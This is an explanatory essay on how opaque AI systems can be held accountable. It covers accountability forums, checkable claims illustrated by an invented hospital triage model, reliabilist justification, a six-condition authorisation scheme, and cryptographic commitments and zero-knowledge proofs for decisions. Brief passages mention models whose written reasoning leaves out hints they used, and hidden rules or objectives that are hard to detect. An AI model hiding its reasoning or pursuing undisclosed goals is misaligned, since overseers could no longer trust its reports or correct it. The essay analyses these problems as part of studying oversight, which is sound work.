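# Can a black box be held accountable through claims that outsiders can check?

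## Black boxes, claims and accountability

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose workings they either cannot see or cannot understand. The formula behind a credit score is a black box to the borrower. A large neural network, a program that adjusts many internal numbers until its outputs fit its training examples, is partly a black box even to the engineers who built it. Whether a system is a black box depends on the observer, since a vendor can understand a system that is opaque to the people its results affect.

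People rely on black-box systems for decisions about loans, diagnoses and prison sentences, and when one does harm, they want someone to answer for it. Some say the owner should disclose how the system works. Others would let the owner keep all or most of that private, but require the owner to make specific claims about the system that outsiders can test. The second approach demands less of the owner, and its critics suspect it is too lenient.

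### Secrecy and complexity

Opacity, the condition of being a black box, has more than one cause. Jenna Burrell, a sociologist, separated the causes in a 2016 paper, *How the Machine "Thinks"*. Sometimes the owner keeps the workings secret, to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming the system. Sometimes the workings defeat understanding even in full view, because a model with a vast number of interacting parts does not reason on a human scale. (Burrell also counted the onlooker's own lack of technical training, which a court or regulator can often cure by hiring an expert.)

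Both secrecy and complexity can make a system hard to understand, and *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) gives an example of each. In 2016, a civil society organisation exposed American judges' use of a biased sentencing tool. The judges did not understand its criteria, at least partly because the method was proprietary. In the other example, the discussion site Reddit released code showing how its content moderation algorithm worked, but prominent computer scientists could not agree on how to interpret it.

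A remedy for secrecy may do nothing about complexity, and vice versa. A court order that makes a vendor hand over its code does not make the code easier to understand. Better tools for interpreting neural networks do not help a defendant if the vendor refuses to give the defendant's lawyer access to the network. Many commercial systems are both secret and complex, so a regulator who wins a long fight over disclosure may receive a file of several billion numbers that is still hard to interpret.

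### Who answers, and to whom

Lechterman complains that no two commentators on AI seem to use "accountability" in precisely the same way. Some use it to mean little more than good conduct, others a narrow check that software complies with the law. A tighter definition comes from the study of public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens's 2007 paper on the European Union, treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional tribunal or a journalist.

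In an accountability relation, the actor first tells the forum what it did, and must also give reasons when something has gone wrong. The forum can then question both the conduct and the adequacy of the information before it passes judgement. After that the actor may face consequences, from a fine to a ruined reputation, and sometimes a reward. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, even if none follow in a given case, because otherwise the actor is merely handing out information. The forum need not impose them itself. Many ombudsmen can only expose and recommend, and they leave it to parliament to apply pressure.

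An actor usually faces several forums, which want different information and apply different standards, so it can satisfy one and fail another. Lechterman cites the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, who found the World Bank remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. A software vendor can likewise satisfy its customers while having no duty to the people they use the product on.

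Transparency, meaning the disclosure of a system's workings to outsiders, supplies material only for the first step. Bovens calls openness a very important prerequisite but insufficient, because nobody in particular has to examine what is disclosed. In *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, the technology scholar danah boyd (2016) gives the example of Heartbleed, a security flaw that entered the widely used OpenSSL code in 2011. Anyone could read the code, hundreds of thousands of web servers depended on it, everyone agreed on what it was supposed to do, and many businesses had a financial interest in its security. The flaw still remained for two and a half years. boyd concludes that publishing complex code does very little for accountability. That is a little stronger than the case supports, since outsiders did eventually find the flaw, and secret code would have given them less to work with.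 Heartbleed does show that the public is a weak forum when it may examine a system but has no duty to do so.

She also objects that outsiders would learn almost nothing from Facebook's News Feed algorithm without its data, because it ranks posts by comparing each user's behaviour with that of other users. But releasing the data would compromise users' privacy.

On Bovens's definition, the actor held accountable has to be a person or an organisation, not the machine itself. Lechterman reports a different view from Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who hold that an artificial agent cannot be responsible for wrongdoing but can be accountable for it, since people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. But deleting a faulty model is a repair. It leaves the injured person with nobody who owes her an explanation or stands to lose anything if the explanation is poor.

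It is hard to identify who should be held accountable. Bovens describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people handle a decision that no individual clearly made it. Software makes this worse, because a product may rest on third-party data and components whose origins nobody recorded. Forums can blame the person at the top of the hierarchy or try to weigh each individual's contribution. Courts and regulators often hold the organisation as a whole to account for the result, so they don't have to work out which official did what. With AI there are commonly two organisations, the one that built the system and the one that uses it. The European Union's AI Act calls them provider and deployer and gives each its own duties.

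For Lechterman, accountability requires the actor and the forum to broadly agree on who owes an account to whom, for what, and by which standard. A vendor who promises a "safe" and "fair" product has not agreed to any of these terms.

### The parts of an inspectable claim

An inspectable claim, which much of the literature calls a "verifiable claim", is a statement about a system specific enough that someone other than its maker can check it and could show it to be false. Engineers have long worked with something similar. The international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), describes an assurance case, a document that supports a claim with an argument from tangible evidence in a given context. It is usually called a safety case when the claim is that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. The claim concerns selected properties of the system,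 typically uncertain ones about which people need high confidence. The argument should establish the claim only to a stated level of confidence, and the owner has to revise the document when the design, the use or the surroundings change. The standard governs the document's form but not the quality of its contents, so a bad argument can comply with it.

In an invented example, a company sells a hospital a model that sorts patients arriving at the emergency department into five levels of priority, using their age, pulse, blood pressure and the nurse's notes. The company keeps the model secret, and because it is a large neural network, publishing it would not give readers a rule they could understand. The company calls the product safe in its brochure, but nobody can check that claim. The table shows what the company and the hospital might commit to instead.

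| Part of the claim | The triage model |
|---|---|
| System and version | Version 3.2, with the settings in force on 1 March |
| Use | Advising nurses, who make the final decision, on adults who walk into this hospital's emergency department |
| Measure | Among patients who die or need intensive care within 24 hours of arrival, the share whom the model placed in the two lowest levels |
| Threshold | No more than 1 in 100 |
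| Evidence | A log of every such arrival over six months, with the model's ranking stored before anyone knew the outcome |
| Who may check | The regional health inspectorate, which picks its own records and reruns the model on them |
| When it lapses | After twelve months, or at once if the company alters the model or the hospital uses it on other patients |
| What follows if it is false | The hospital switches the model off and tells the patients affected; the company repays the year's fee |

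Each row rules out an excuse. If the claim doesn't specify a version, the company can blame a bad result on last month's model. If it doesn't specify a use, the hospital can start ranking children with a system that nobody tested on children, and still quote the old figures. The lapse date matters because patients and treatments change even when the software does not. Without the last row, the exercise would be publicity rather than accountability in Bovens's sense. Whether a court would add its own penalties is a legal question.

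The row on checking needs the most care. An audit is an examination of claims and practices by a party independent of those who made them. It provides assurance, which is justified confidence for people who did no checking themselves. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, note that outsiders do not regard a company's internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. The inspectorate therefore chooses the records. Black-box access means being able to send inputs to the model and see its outputs, but nothing more. This is enough to check the claim without the source code if the inspectorate also has the patients' outcomes and can be sure that it is testing the copy used on the ward. How many records it needs depends on how rare the critical patients are.

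That is a reasonable claim, but it leaves out a lot. A model that put every patient in the top level would meet the threshold, since it would never miss a critical case, but it would be useless. The hospital therefore also needs a claim about how many patients with minor complaints the model puts in the top level.

The average can also hide a higher error rate in one group. Suppose one critical patient in ten speaks little of the local language, and the model ranks 6 per cent of those patients too low, against 0.4 per cent of the rest. The overall rate is 0.96 per cent, just inside the limit, but patients in the smaller group are fifteen times as likely as the others to be ranked too low.

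The measure covers the model's ranking, but what happens to a patient depends on how a nurse uses that ranking. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, borrow the term "framing trap" for the mistake of treating a component's accuracy or fairness score as if it described the whole decision process. A hospital that met its threshold could still make this mistake. The claim also includes no comparison with nurses working without the model, who might do better.

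Six months of good results would also not prove that the model lacks a hidden rule, such as one that favours patients with a certain insurer only when the ward is full. Saying that no such rule exists is an absence claim, a claim that a system lacks some property, which is much harder to check than an error rate. A patient who waited five hours could not learn why from the table. They would have to ask separately for an explanation, an account of why the system gave that particular output.

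An inspector can establish that the model misses fewer than 1 critical patient in 100, but someone else has to decide whether 1 in 100 is tolerable. boyd's main complaint about calls for open algorithms is that people make them before settling what they value, such as whether fairness means giving everyone equal opportunity or combating inequity. Lechterman likewise holds that accountability can verify compliance with principles once people have settled them, but cannot supply the principles. He allows that the demand for an account can push the parties to state their standards. The blank row marked "threshold" would push a hospital board to do so.

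### Enough for which purpose

Few people want perfect transparency, with every line of code, internal number and training record open to everyone, though debates about black boxes often treat it as the alternative. Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist whose argument Lechterman relays, argues that full disclosure would be undesirable where it exposed private data or trade secrets, or endangered national security. In the triage example, the hospital would help nobody by posting six months of patient records online. Even critics who would keep black boxes out of high-stakes decisions altogether mainly ask that the people who design and operate the tool understand it well, which doesn't require publishing everything.

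Hardly anyone thinks a brochure is enough to hold a black box accountable, but people disagree about how much more disclosure is needed. That disagreement is easier to work through if transparency is treated as a matter of degree. Brännström and colleagues propose that a system is transparent to a given person to the degree that the person's legitimate questions, those arising from her rights and duties, can be answered from its structure. They developed the idea on an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was assessing before adoption. A rejected candidate asks why she was rejected, a recruiter asks how the tool produced the scores, and an auditor asks whether all candidates were treated equally. These questions require different information, so a disclosure that satisfies the auditor may be useless to the candidate. Verma and colleagues argue that an independent party can audit a system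 against set standards even if the system is not transparent or explainable, as long as the necessary documents, logs and access are available, though transparency and explainability still improve the audit.

Access also comes in degrees. White-box access goes further than black-box access by letting outsiders examine a model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while handling a given input). The triage claim about missed patients needs only black-box access. A claim about hidden rules may need white-box access, and even that may not be enough if no one can interpret what they find. Whether a set of claims is enough therefore depends on the purpose, who checks the claims, and what access they have.

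Five answers have serious defenders, and each would ask something different of the hospital:

- Tested performance is enough: if the model does well in fair trials on real patients, the hospital can use it without knowing how it works.
- Systems should prove their claims: the company should supply technical evidence, such as a mathematical or cryptographic proof, that outsiders can verify without having to trust the company or see its secrets.
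- Independent inspectors should check claims in private: a qualified body should see whatever it needs under a duty of confidence, and the public should rely on its findings.
- The inside must be understood: good results can come from bad mechanisms, so where lives are at stake someone has to know how the model reaches its rankings.
- Affected people are owed reasons: the patient who waited five hours is entitled to an account of her own case that she can dispute, however well the model does on average.

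## The view that tested performance is enough

On this view, the vendor of the hospital's secret triage model has to answer only for the model's results. The hospital should run the model on real arrivals, compare its rankings with what happened to the patients and with what the nurses would have done, and keep it if patients do better.

*All Boxes Are Black* (2020) recounts a dilemma that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, used to make the case for this view. A cancer patient can choose a black-box AI surgeon with a 90 per cent cure rate or a human surgeon with an 80 per cent cure rate, and Hinton asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal. Vicki Boykis, who works with data, jokingly replied with a choice between two AI surgeons that both cure 80 per cent of patients, one running on outdated software and the other on spreadsheet lookups. Her point is fair, because a cure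 rate describes past patients, and the next patient also needs to know that someone is maintaining the machine. Hinton also takes the cure rates as given, although in practice they are the hardest thing to establish.

### The argument from medicine

The most developed case for this view comes from medical ethics. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Patients suffer avoidable harm when a hospital uses a less accurate method in place of a more accurate one.
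2. Medicine understands causes only in fragments. Doctors have prescribed effective drugs for decades without knowing how they work, and have harmed patients with treatments that rested on a persuasive theory. A good explanation is therefore weak evidence that a treatment or a diagnosis is right.
3. Careful trials can show how accurate a method is without showing how it works.
4. Doctors' own judgement is often opaque too, so rejecting an opaque machine in favour of a doctor doesn't get rid of opacity.
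5. So regulators should allow a system for the specific tasks on which trials have shown it to be accurate, and should not refuse it merely because nobody can explain it.

On this view, a regulator would approve a model for a stated task, much as it approves a drug for stated conditions, and would discourage untested uses. Before a hospital adopted the model, a trial would have to follow patients forward and compare the model with the existing standard of care on outcomes that matter to them. The hospital would keep checking the model's performance after adopting it.

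The argument also depends on its second premise, which is about medicine. Structural engineers, by contrast, can explain why an arch will bear a load, and their explanations are good evidence that it will. An engineer who declined to explain a design and offered only a record of bridges still standing would be withholding useful evidence. The third premise requires an outcome that testers can observe. They can check records to see whether an emergency patient died within 24 hours, but there is no comparable record of whether a prison sentence was just.

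### Why a reliable process might justify belief

Premise 3 raises the question of what justifies a nurse in believing the model when she cannot say why it placed a patient in level two. One answer is reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. For example, a person who sees a cup on the table is justified in believing it is there, even if she knows nothing about optics.

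Juan Durán and Nico Formanek adapted the theory to computer simulations in 2018, under the name computational reliabilism. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma 2021) applied it to medical AI, and *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extended it to machine learning more widely. By Durán's definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose at hand. Durán treats reliability as a propensity, which is how the algorithm would perform over a suitable range of cases. A good track record is evidence of that propensity, but it might also be luck.

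Nobody can observe a propensity directly, so the theory relies on indicators that people can examine without opening the algorithm. Durán and Formanek listed four:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification compares the program's answers with known solutions, and validation compares them with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers check whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of, say, a poor simplification.
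- **A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.** Programmers keep the techniques that worked before and drop those that failed.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge the design and the results.

Durán later sorted such indicators into three types: technical performance, the use of established scientific knowledge in building the algorithm, and scrutiny by a wider community. His example of scrutiny is an AI search that proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists objected that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against viruses, and the team behind the search accepted limits on when its output was reliable.

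Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency cannot supply the justification. Suppose a model, A, classifies skin cancers, and engineers add a second program, P, which displays the features of a mole that led to A's answer. The doctor needs a reason to believe that P correctly shows how A reached its answer, since P may ignore variables that mattered or group cases in a biased way. If the doctor may trust P only once it is transparent, someone must explain P, then explain that explanation, and so on.

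This regress is a problem for explanation programs added to a black box, but it is a weak objection to a model simple enough to read directly, such as a points score that a nurse can add up. Durán and Jongsma reply only briefly to people who prefer such models, asking whether interpretable algorithms would defeat the purpose of having AI. That depends on how much less accurate the simple model is, which someone would have to measure.

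Reliabilism also offers a way out of the regress. Engineers can test P by changing a feature that it marks as important and seeing whether A's answer changes. If P passes enough of these tests, the doctor may trust it as a reliable process, on the same grounds that Durán and Jongsma accept for A. So the regress rules out transparency as the only source of justification, but not as one of several. Durán and Jongsma nearly concede this late in the paper, when they add transparency to the list of indicators and call it "necessary, although not sufficient". That is hard to reconcile with their opening claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency.

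Durán uses a notorious case from 2016 to test how much weight accuracy should carry among the indicators. The computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort ID photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal", using over 1,850 photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which Durán reads as about 95 per cent of faces classified correctly. Strictly, the measure gives the chance that the network ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original network had apparently found some real pattern in the photographs.

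Durán holds that the network, however accurate, still doesn't justify anyone in believing that a particular man is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network has no connection to any established research on them.

Someone who cares only about test results could reject the network more simply, by arguing that it would fail on a larger and more varied set of faces. Durán shares that suspicion, but he would still object if the network passed such a test. In this he differs from proponents of the medical argument, who trust trials because accepted theory is so often wrong. If an output had to agree with established science before anyone could believe it, no algorithm could correct the science. Durán's version of the view requires considerably more than a good score, though he allows that clinical trials could later justify belief in a drug suggested by pure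 data analysis.

### Reliable for whom, and on whose word

A score always comes from particular cases. Durán gives the example of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. He describes it as a success in the United States, though he adds that reporters found many of IBM's claims exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best judgement. (This is an imperfect test, since the doctors could be wrong.) He concludes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally.

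A model's performance can also differ between two tasks in the same office. *The Checking Problem* (2026) reports tests of AI models on the work of regulated firms. One model with openly published weights scored 0.927 across all the workflows but 0.319 on reconciliation, which here meant judging whether a statement's figures agreed and finding the size of any discrepancy. If a firm had bought the model on its overall score and then used it to reconcile accounts, that score would not have been good evidence that the model could do the task.

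Defenders of testing can reply that this calls for better-specified tests, since finding the problem only required scoring reconciliation separately, and opening the model would not have been the obvious way to find it. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose making such testing part of AI regulation, modeled on aircraft certification. Their statistical tools compute an upper bound on a system's failure rate without access to its internals. The bound applies only to inputs like those the tester sampled, so the regulator still has to decide whether the sample resembles the intended use.

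Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that computational reliabilism also needs to account for who is reading the output. They discuss a rescue robot that helps police and other emergency services explore dangerous places. Its camera software may label an object "door, 100%". An engineer who knows the software's limits will treat the label with caution, while a new user may take it as beyond doubt. The robot also maps radiation, but the map has so far been designed only for radiation from solid objects. An officer who doesn't know that could misjudge a contaminated laboratory even if the map was working as designed. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that reliability is a property of the whole process that leads to a person's belief, including that person's training, and can differ between two people looking at the same screen.

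They add that the required rate of true beliefs should rise with the moral stakes. Being right "most of the time" might be enough for a program that sorts holiday photographs, but it would be reckless to accept that standard for a radiation map. The assessor would also have to look separately at false alarms, missed dangers and error rates in different social groups.

Most users cannot judge any of this themselves, since patients lack the means to inspect a validation study and nurses lack the time. Schmidt and Blatt therefore assign the work to certifiers, institutions that assess systems against recognised standards under the oversight of expert communities. Certifiers would receive a "construction model", a document that lists the crucial design choices, the main components and how they interact, and the problems developers foresee. Without it, a certifier would have little idea where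 errors might come from. Schmidt and Blatt accept that this brings back some transparency, and they doubt that reliability can replace explanation in every sensitive use.

They think most people in liberal democracies are justified in trusting certifiers, because free speech allows others to expose misconduct. This only partly answers the question of who certifies the indicators. Exposure requires someone with the access and the motive to look, and a certifier paid by the vendor has a motive to look less hard. The patient's justification therefore depends on how well the institution works, which is a factual matter.

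### Human experts as a precedent

Institutions already do this for human experts. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people often demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. According to Durán and Jongsma, Zerilli's group rejects the assumption that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions. A doctor can give reasons for a diagnosis, but she may have come up with them only afterwards.

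Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, develop the comparison with a surgeon. A licensing board has no theory of how her brain produces each decision. It relies on training, examinations and supervised practice before she works alone, then on monitoring, liability for malpractice and the power to take her licence away. They stress that these institutions justify the comparison more than any likeness between minds and machines does. In their view, requiring an account of the mechanism from every AI system would apply a different standard from the one society applies to experts, rather than a stricter version of it.

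The precedent, then, covers experts with institutions around them, and software differs from a surgeon in ways that affect how those institutions work. One difference is that software comes in identical copies. This helps the examiner, who can run a model on the same patient a thousand times, or change only the patient's insurer and see whether the ranking changes. A surgeon would notice being tested this way. But copies also share their errors. Suppose two nurses each miss one critical patient in 20, and their mistakes are independent. If both assess everyone, they will both miss only one critical patient in 400. Two copies of a model that misses one in 20 will miss the same patients, so the second opinion adds nothing. Real nurses share training and habits, so their errors overlap somewhat, but rarely so completely.

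Scale also has mixed effects. If a surgeon performs 200 operations a year, a fault that harms one patient in 1,000 will show up about once every five years on average. A model with the same fault that ranks 200,000 patients a year would harm 200 of them in that year, but hospitals could detect the fault within days if they recorded and pooled outcomes. Monitoring can therefore work better for software than for people, but a lack of monitoring also does more harm.

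Examinations carry over less well from people to models. When a surgeon passes a hard test, her examiners can reasonably infer that she can manage easier tasks nearby, because human abilities tend to occur together in familiar combinations. The reconciliation result shows how badly that inference can fail for a model. Konrad and colleagues cite a field experiment in which management consultants using AI did better on many tasks but, on one outside the model's abilities, were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer than consultants without it. The experiment used a model from 2023, and a newer one might handle that task. A regulator should therefore license software for much narrower work than it would license a person.

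A surgeon can also answer questions. Her account may be partly a rationalisation, but a tribunal can compare it with the notes, ask what she would have done if the scan had looked different, and hold her to that answer next time. A tribunal cannot question a triage model that returns only a number between one and five. It can question a chatbot, but Konrad and colleagues cite research showing that models which write out their reasoning often leave out hints they used. A surgeon also fears losing her licence, whereas the threat of withdrawal can influence a model's behaviour only through the company that sells it and the hospital that runs it.

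Zerilli and colleagues' argument succeeds against anyone who thinks that human decisions are transparent. But it doesn't justify exempting software from the other requirements society places on experts, and some of the institutions behind those requirements would need rebuilding to suit software.

### Six conditions for authorising a use

Konrad and colleagues propose such a rebuilding in a position paper submitted to the 2026 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The "open-box fallacy" of the title is the belief that permission to deploy a model should depend on understanding its mechanism. They want regulators to authorise a particular use only if it meets six conditions and a named organisation is responsible for it.

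| Condition | Problem it addresses | What an assessor could look at |
|---|---|---|
| Limited domain | Ability varies between similar tasks | The share of logged queries that fall within the declared use |
| Independent checks | A vendor's own evidence may be incomplete or biased | Whether each output has a check, and whether evaluators stay accurate as models improve |
| Monitoring | Performance can change after release | A statistically valid surveillance plan |
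| Accountability | Someone must answer for harm | A named responsible party |
| Contestability | Affected people notice errors that evaluators miss | An appeal route, with response times and results |
| Revocation | New evidence may show that the use should stop | Preset triggers, a named decision-maker and the time taken to act |

Each condition scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 if not. The overall result is the lowest of the six scores, so a zero on any required condition blocks authorisation. Konrad and colleagues allow a weighted average alongside the six scores but never in their place, because an average can hide a missing condition. The triage agreement described earlier names a use, an inspector and a consequence for failure, but gives patients no way to challenge a ranking. Even if it met the other five conditions, it would average 0.83 with equal weights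 and its overall result would be 0. A pass would only allow the regulator to consider the use, since someone must still judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Current practice would often fail to meet the rule's six conditions. *The Open-Box Fallacy* gives illustrative scores to five areas of regulation, and each rates low on at least one condition. Medicine rates well on domain limits and independent checks but poorly on monitoring. A 2024 review found a prospective study for surveillance after release in the documents of only 62 of 692 AI devices approved by the American regulator. Read strictly, the rule would have blocked the other 630, although a missing study in the documents doesn't prove that nobody was monitoring those devices. Criminal justice rates low on four of the six.

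The rule is clear, but the scores it uses may not be. An assessor has to decide whether a slow complaints form counts as an appeal route, or a named manager with no power to stop the system as accountability. The five areas were rated high, medium or low, and Konrad and colleagues do not say whether a medium rating becomes a 1 or a 0. How strict the scheme is would depend largely on that choice and on who made it.

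They also accept that where no plausible check on the outputs exists, a system may advise an accountable person but may not act alone. They concede that evidence from inside a model is necessary where nothing else can reliably detect a problem, as may be true of a hidden objective. Their position now goes well beyond "good results are enough", since it includes independent inspectors and a right to obtain reasons. They reject only the demand that every system be understood before anyone uses it.

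### From a reliable output to a decision

Durán and Jongsma also concede that a reliable algorithm can justify a doctor in believing its output without justifying her in acting on it. They give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, because waiting could mean treating the baby too late. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups believe the algorithm and want to put safety first.

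Patients may also disagree with the goal. A system that ranks treatments by how long they extend life will serve a patient badly if she mainly wants to avoid suffering. Durán and Jongsma recommend that such systems present several suitable treatments and their risks, and that doctors discuss them with the patient. Durán and Jongsma think a doctor can take responsibility for the treatment decision without understanding the algorithm, as doctors already do when they rely on MRI scanners they could not fully explain.

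In the triage case, the model might correctly estimate that a woman with mild symptoms has a 3 per cent chance of needing intensive care. Even with excellent reason to believe the figure, the nurse would still have to decide whether it puts the woman ahead of a man who is in severe pain but not in danger.

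## The view that systems should prove their claims

A trial can show that the hospital's triage model ranked patients well over six months, but it cannot show a particular patient that the hospital used the tested version on her or that nobody changed her ranking afterwards. Supporters of proof want companies to build systems that, as they run, produce evidence of such facts. Anyone could check this evidence without trusting the company or seeing the model.

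In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues set out this view for lawyers and policymakers. They write mainly about decisions such as who gets a visa, a loan or a tax audit. They argue that disclosing a program's source code, the text programmers write, is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair.

### Why code and tests fall short

The source code of a machine-learning system describes how the system learns. The rule that decides cases is in the numbers it learned from data, so someone who reads only the code may find out very little about that rule. Even a public rule leaves doubts about whether it was followed. A traveller pulled aside for an airport search may know the published rule and still wonder whether an official picked her on a whim.

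Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have that property or none do. People can still prove properties of particular programs, especially those designed to make the proof easy. Kroll and colleagues therefore want designers to plan for accountability from the start.

Black-box tests have a different weakness. Testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. A loan form with 30 yes-or-no questions allows more than a billion different applications, so a tester who submitted a million would have tried less than 0.1 per cent of them. A random sample can still give a good estimate of the average error rate, but it would probably miss a rule that penalises people with one combination of postcode, sex and birth month, which may be enough to single out an individual.

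Software verification avoids this problem by proving mathematically that a program has a property for all inputs. Airbus has used it on aircraft software, and researchers have verified an entire operating system. In a draft of the article, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) cite the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, as an example of what can happen without strong evidence. The machine was approved based on its manufacturer's claims, but a subtle bug let it give patients unsafe doses. Six accidents followed, and three people died. Even verification would have shown only that the software matched its specification, which can itself be wrong.

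### Fixing the rule in advance

Kroll and colleagues focus on a property they call procedural regularity, which requires a decision-maker to apply the same rule to everyone and to fix that rule before knowing whom it will affect. Each decision must also be reproducible from the rule and the inputs, and no interested party may control any random choice. A harsh or foolish rule can meet these requirements. The idea comes from American due process law, which requires rules of general application rather than rules made for one person.

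To show that it fixed the rule in advance, a decision-maker can use a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope whose contents nobody can swap. In a simple version, a lender computes

*c* = *H*(*rule*, *r*)

- *rule* is the exact computer file that contains the decision rule.
- *r* is a long random number that the lender keeps secret.
- *H* is a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string.
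- *c* is the resulting string, which is the commitment.

The lender publishes *c* somewhere that establishes the date, such as a newspaper, and keeps *rule* and *r* to itself. Nobody can work back from *c* to the rule, and the lender cannot, with any realistic amount of computing power, find a second rule and random number that give the same *c*. If a court later orders the lender to hand over *rule* and *r*, the court can compute *H*(*rule*, *r*) and compare the result with *c*. A match shows that the lender had exactly this rule on the date of publication.

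The random number *r* prevents others from guessing the decision. Without it, a neighbour could compute *H*("approve") and *H*("refuse") and see which one matched the lender's commitment. With *r* included, he would have to guess *r* too.

A dishonest lender can still commit to nonsense, or destroy *r* so that nobody can open the commitment. A court would then know that something was wrong but not what. Kroll and colleagues note that the court could assume the missing file would have counted against the lender, as American courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence. But that requires a case to reach court, and until then outsiders learn nothing from the commitment about how the lender decides.

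### Proving a decision without showing the rule

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a contractor could prove that she had paid enough tax on her sales without disclosing her prices. To use such a proof, the lender makes three commitments for each application:

*c*₁ = *H*(*rule*, *r*₁)  
*c*₂ = *H*(*input*, *r*₂)  
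*c*₃ = *H*(*decision*, *r*₃)

It then proves that it knows a rule, an input, a decision and three random numbers that produce these strings, and that applying the rule to the input gives the decision.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) outlines how modern proofs of this kind work. Software first rewrites the calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications of whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, much as hours wrap around at twelve. The lender encodes all the intermediate results in polynomials and commits to them. The checker then asks for the polynomials' values at a few random points.

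Checking a few points is enough because two different polynomials rarely have the same value at a random point. If their degree is at most a million, they can match at no more than a million points. With 10¹⁸ points to choose from, the chance that one random check fails to tell them apart is at most one in a trillion. Random numbers mixed into the polynomials keep the answers from revealing the secret values. The lender can use a hash function to generate the checker's random questions, which lets it publish a single proof that anyone can check.

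Suppose the lender announces that an applicant's income, minus some multiple of her yearly debt payments, must reach some threshold. It keeps the multiple, 2, and the threshold, £20,000, secret. On 1 March it publishes a commitment to both numbers. On 10 March a woman applies with an income of £40,000 and debt payments of £12,000. Her score is 40,000 − 2 × 12,000 = 16,000, so the lender refuses her. It publishes commitments to her figures and to the refusal, together with the proof, and sends her *r*₂ and *r*₃.

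| Who | What they see | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | Her figures, the refusal, *r*₂, *r*₃, the three commitments and the proof | The lender used the figures she gave, and the rule it fixed on 1 March leads to a refusal |
| The public | The commitments and proofs for every application | The lender applied the same rule in every published case |
| A court that orders disclosure | The multiple, the threshold and any files it needs | The numbers match the commitment of 1 March, and the rule is lawful |

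If an employee refused someone with a score of £26,000, the lender could not produce a valid proof. If the lender raised the threshold to exclude someone, it would need a new commitment, which would differ from the one published on 1 March. The public can detect either problem without learning who applied or who got a loan.

The same method can prove other properties of a decision. The lender's software could run the rule again with the applicant's recorded sex reversed, and the proof could show that the result stayed the same. That check would not catch a rule that used other information as a substitute for sex. In a statement for a 2016 conference at Yale, Kroll and colleagues note that an address on a credit application can support a strong inference about race. The lender could also prove that its rule ignores addresses, but someone would have to think to request that proof.

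The proof also does not keep the rule secret forever, because applicants could estimate the multiple and the threshold by pooling their figures and results.

### Fair random choices

Lotteries need a further step, because nobody can tell from a program's code whether its operator ran it once or kept running it until a friend won. If the friend had a 1 per cent chance, the operator would need about 100 runs on average, which a computer might finish in minutes.

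Kroll and colleagues apply their method to the American Diversity Visa Lottery, which offers 50,000 permanent-resident visas a year. Some applicants suspect that the government favours its friends, and winners can face reprisals from people who take the visa as evidence of secret collaboration. The first results announced for the 2012 lottery were also wrong, because of programming errors and lax management. Publishing all the data would expose the applicants, many of whom want to keep their applications secret.

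Under the proposed design, the State Department would take its random numbers from a seed, a short starting value from which a program computes all the others. One way to build a seed for each applicant is

*seed* = *H*(*s*, *p*, *id*)

The department chooses *s* and commits to it before applications open. Officials draw *p* later at a public ceremony, as state lotteries do. The department cannot control this draw, and it cannot choose *s* to suit the result because it has already committed to *s*. The value *id* identifies the application. Once *s* and *p* are fixed, anyone who has the files can rerun the lottery and get the same winners. People without the files can rely on a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program and the committed applications produced the announced result.

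### What the proof leaves open

The proof in the loan example shows only that the lender counted debt payments twice for everyone, not that this is fair or that it predicts who will repay.

A proof also doesn't show that the inputs are true. If the applicant overstates her income, the lender can still prove that it applied its rule correctly, even though the figure was false. In the visa lottery, officials could add invented applicants and give any places these won to people they favoured. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this, and refer to research on secure voting for ways to prove that nobody has added entries. In the hospital, a proof would be just as valid if someone had recorded the patient's pulse wrongly.

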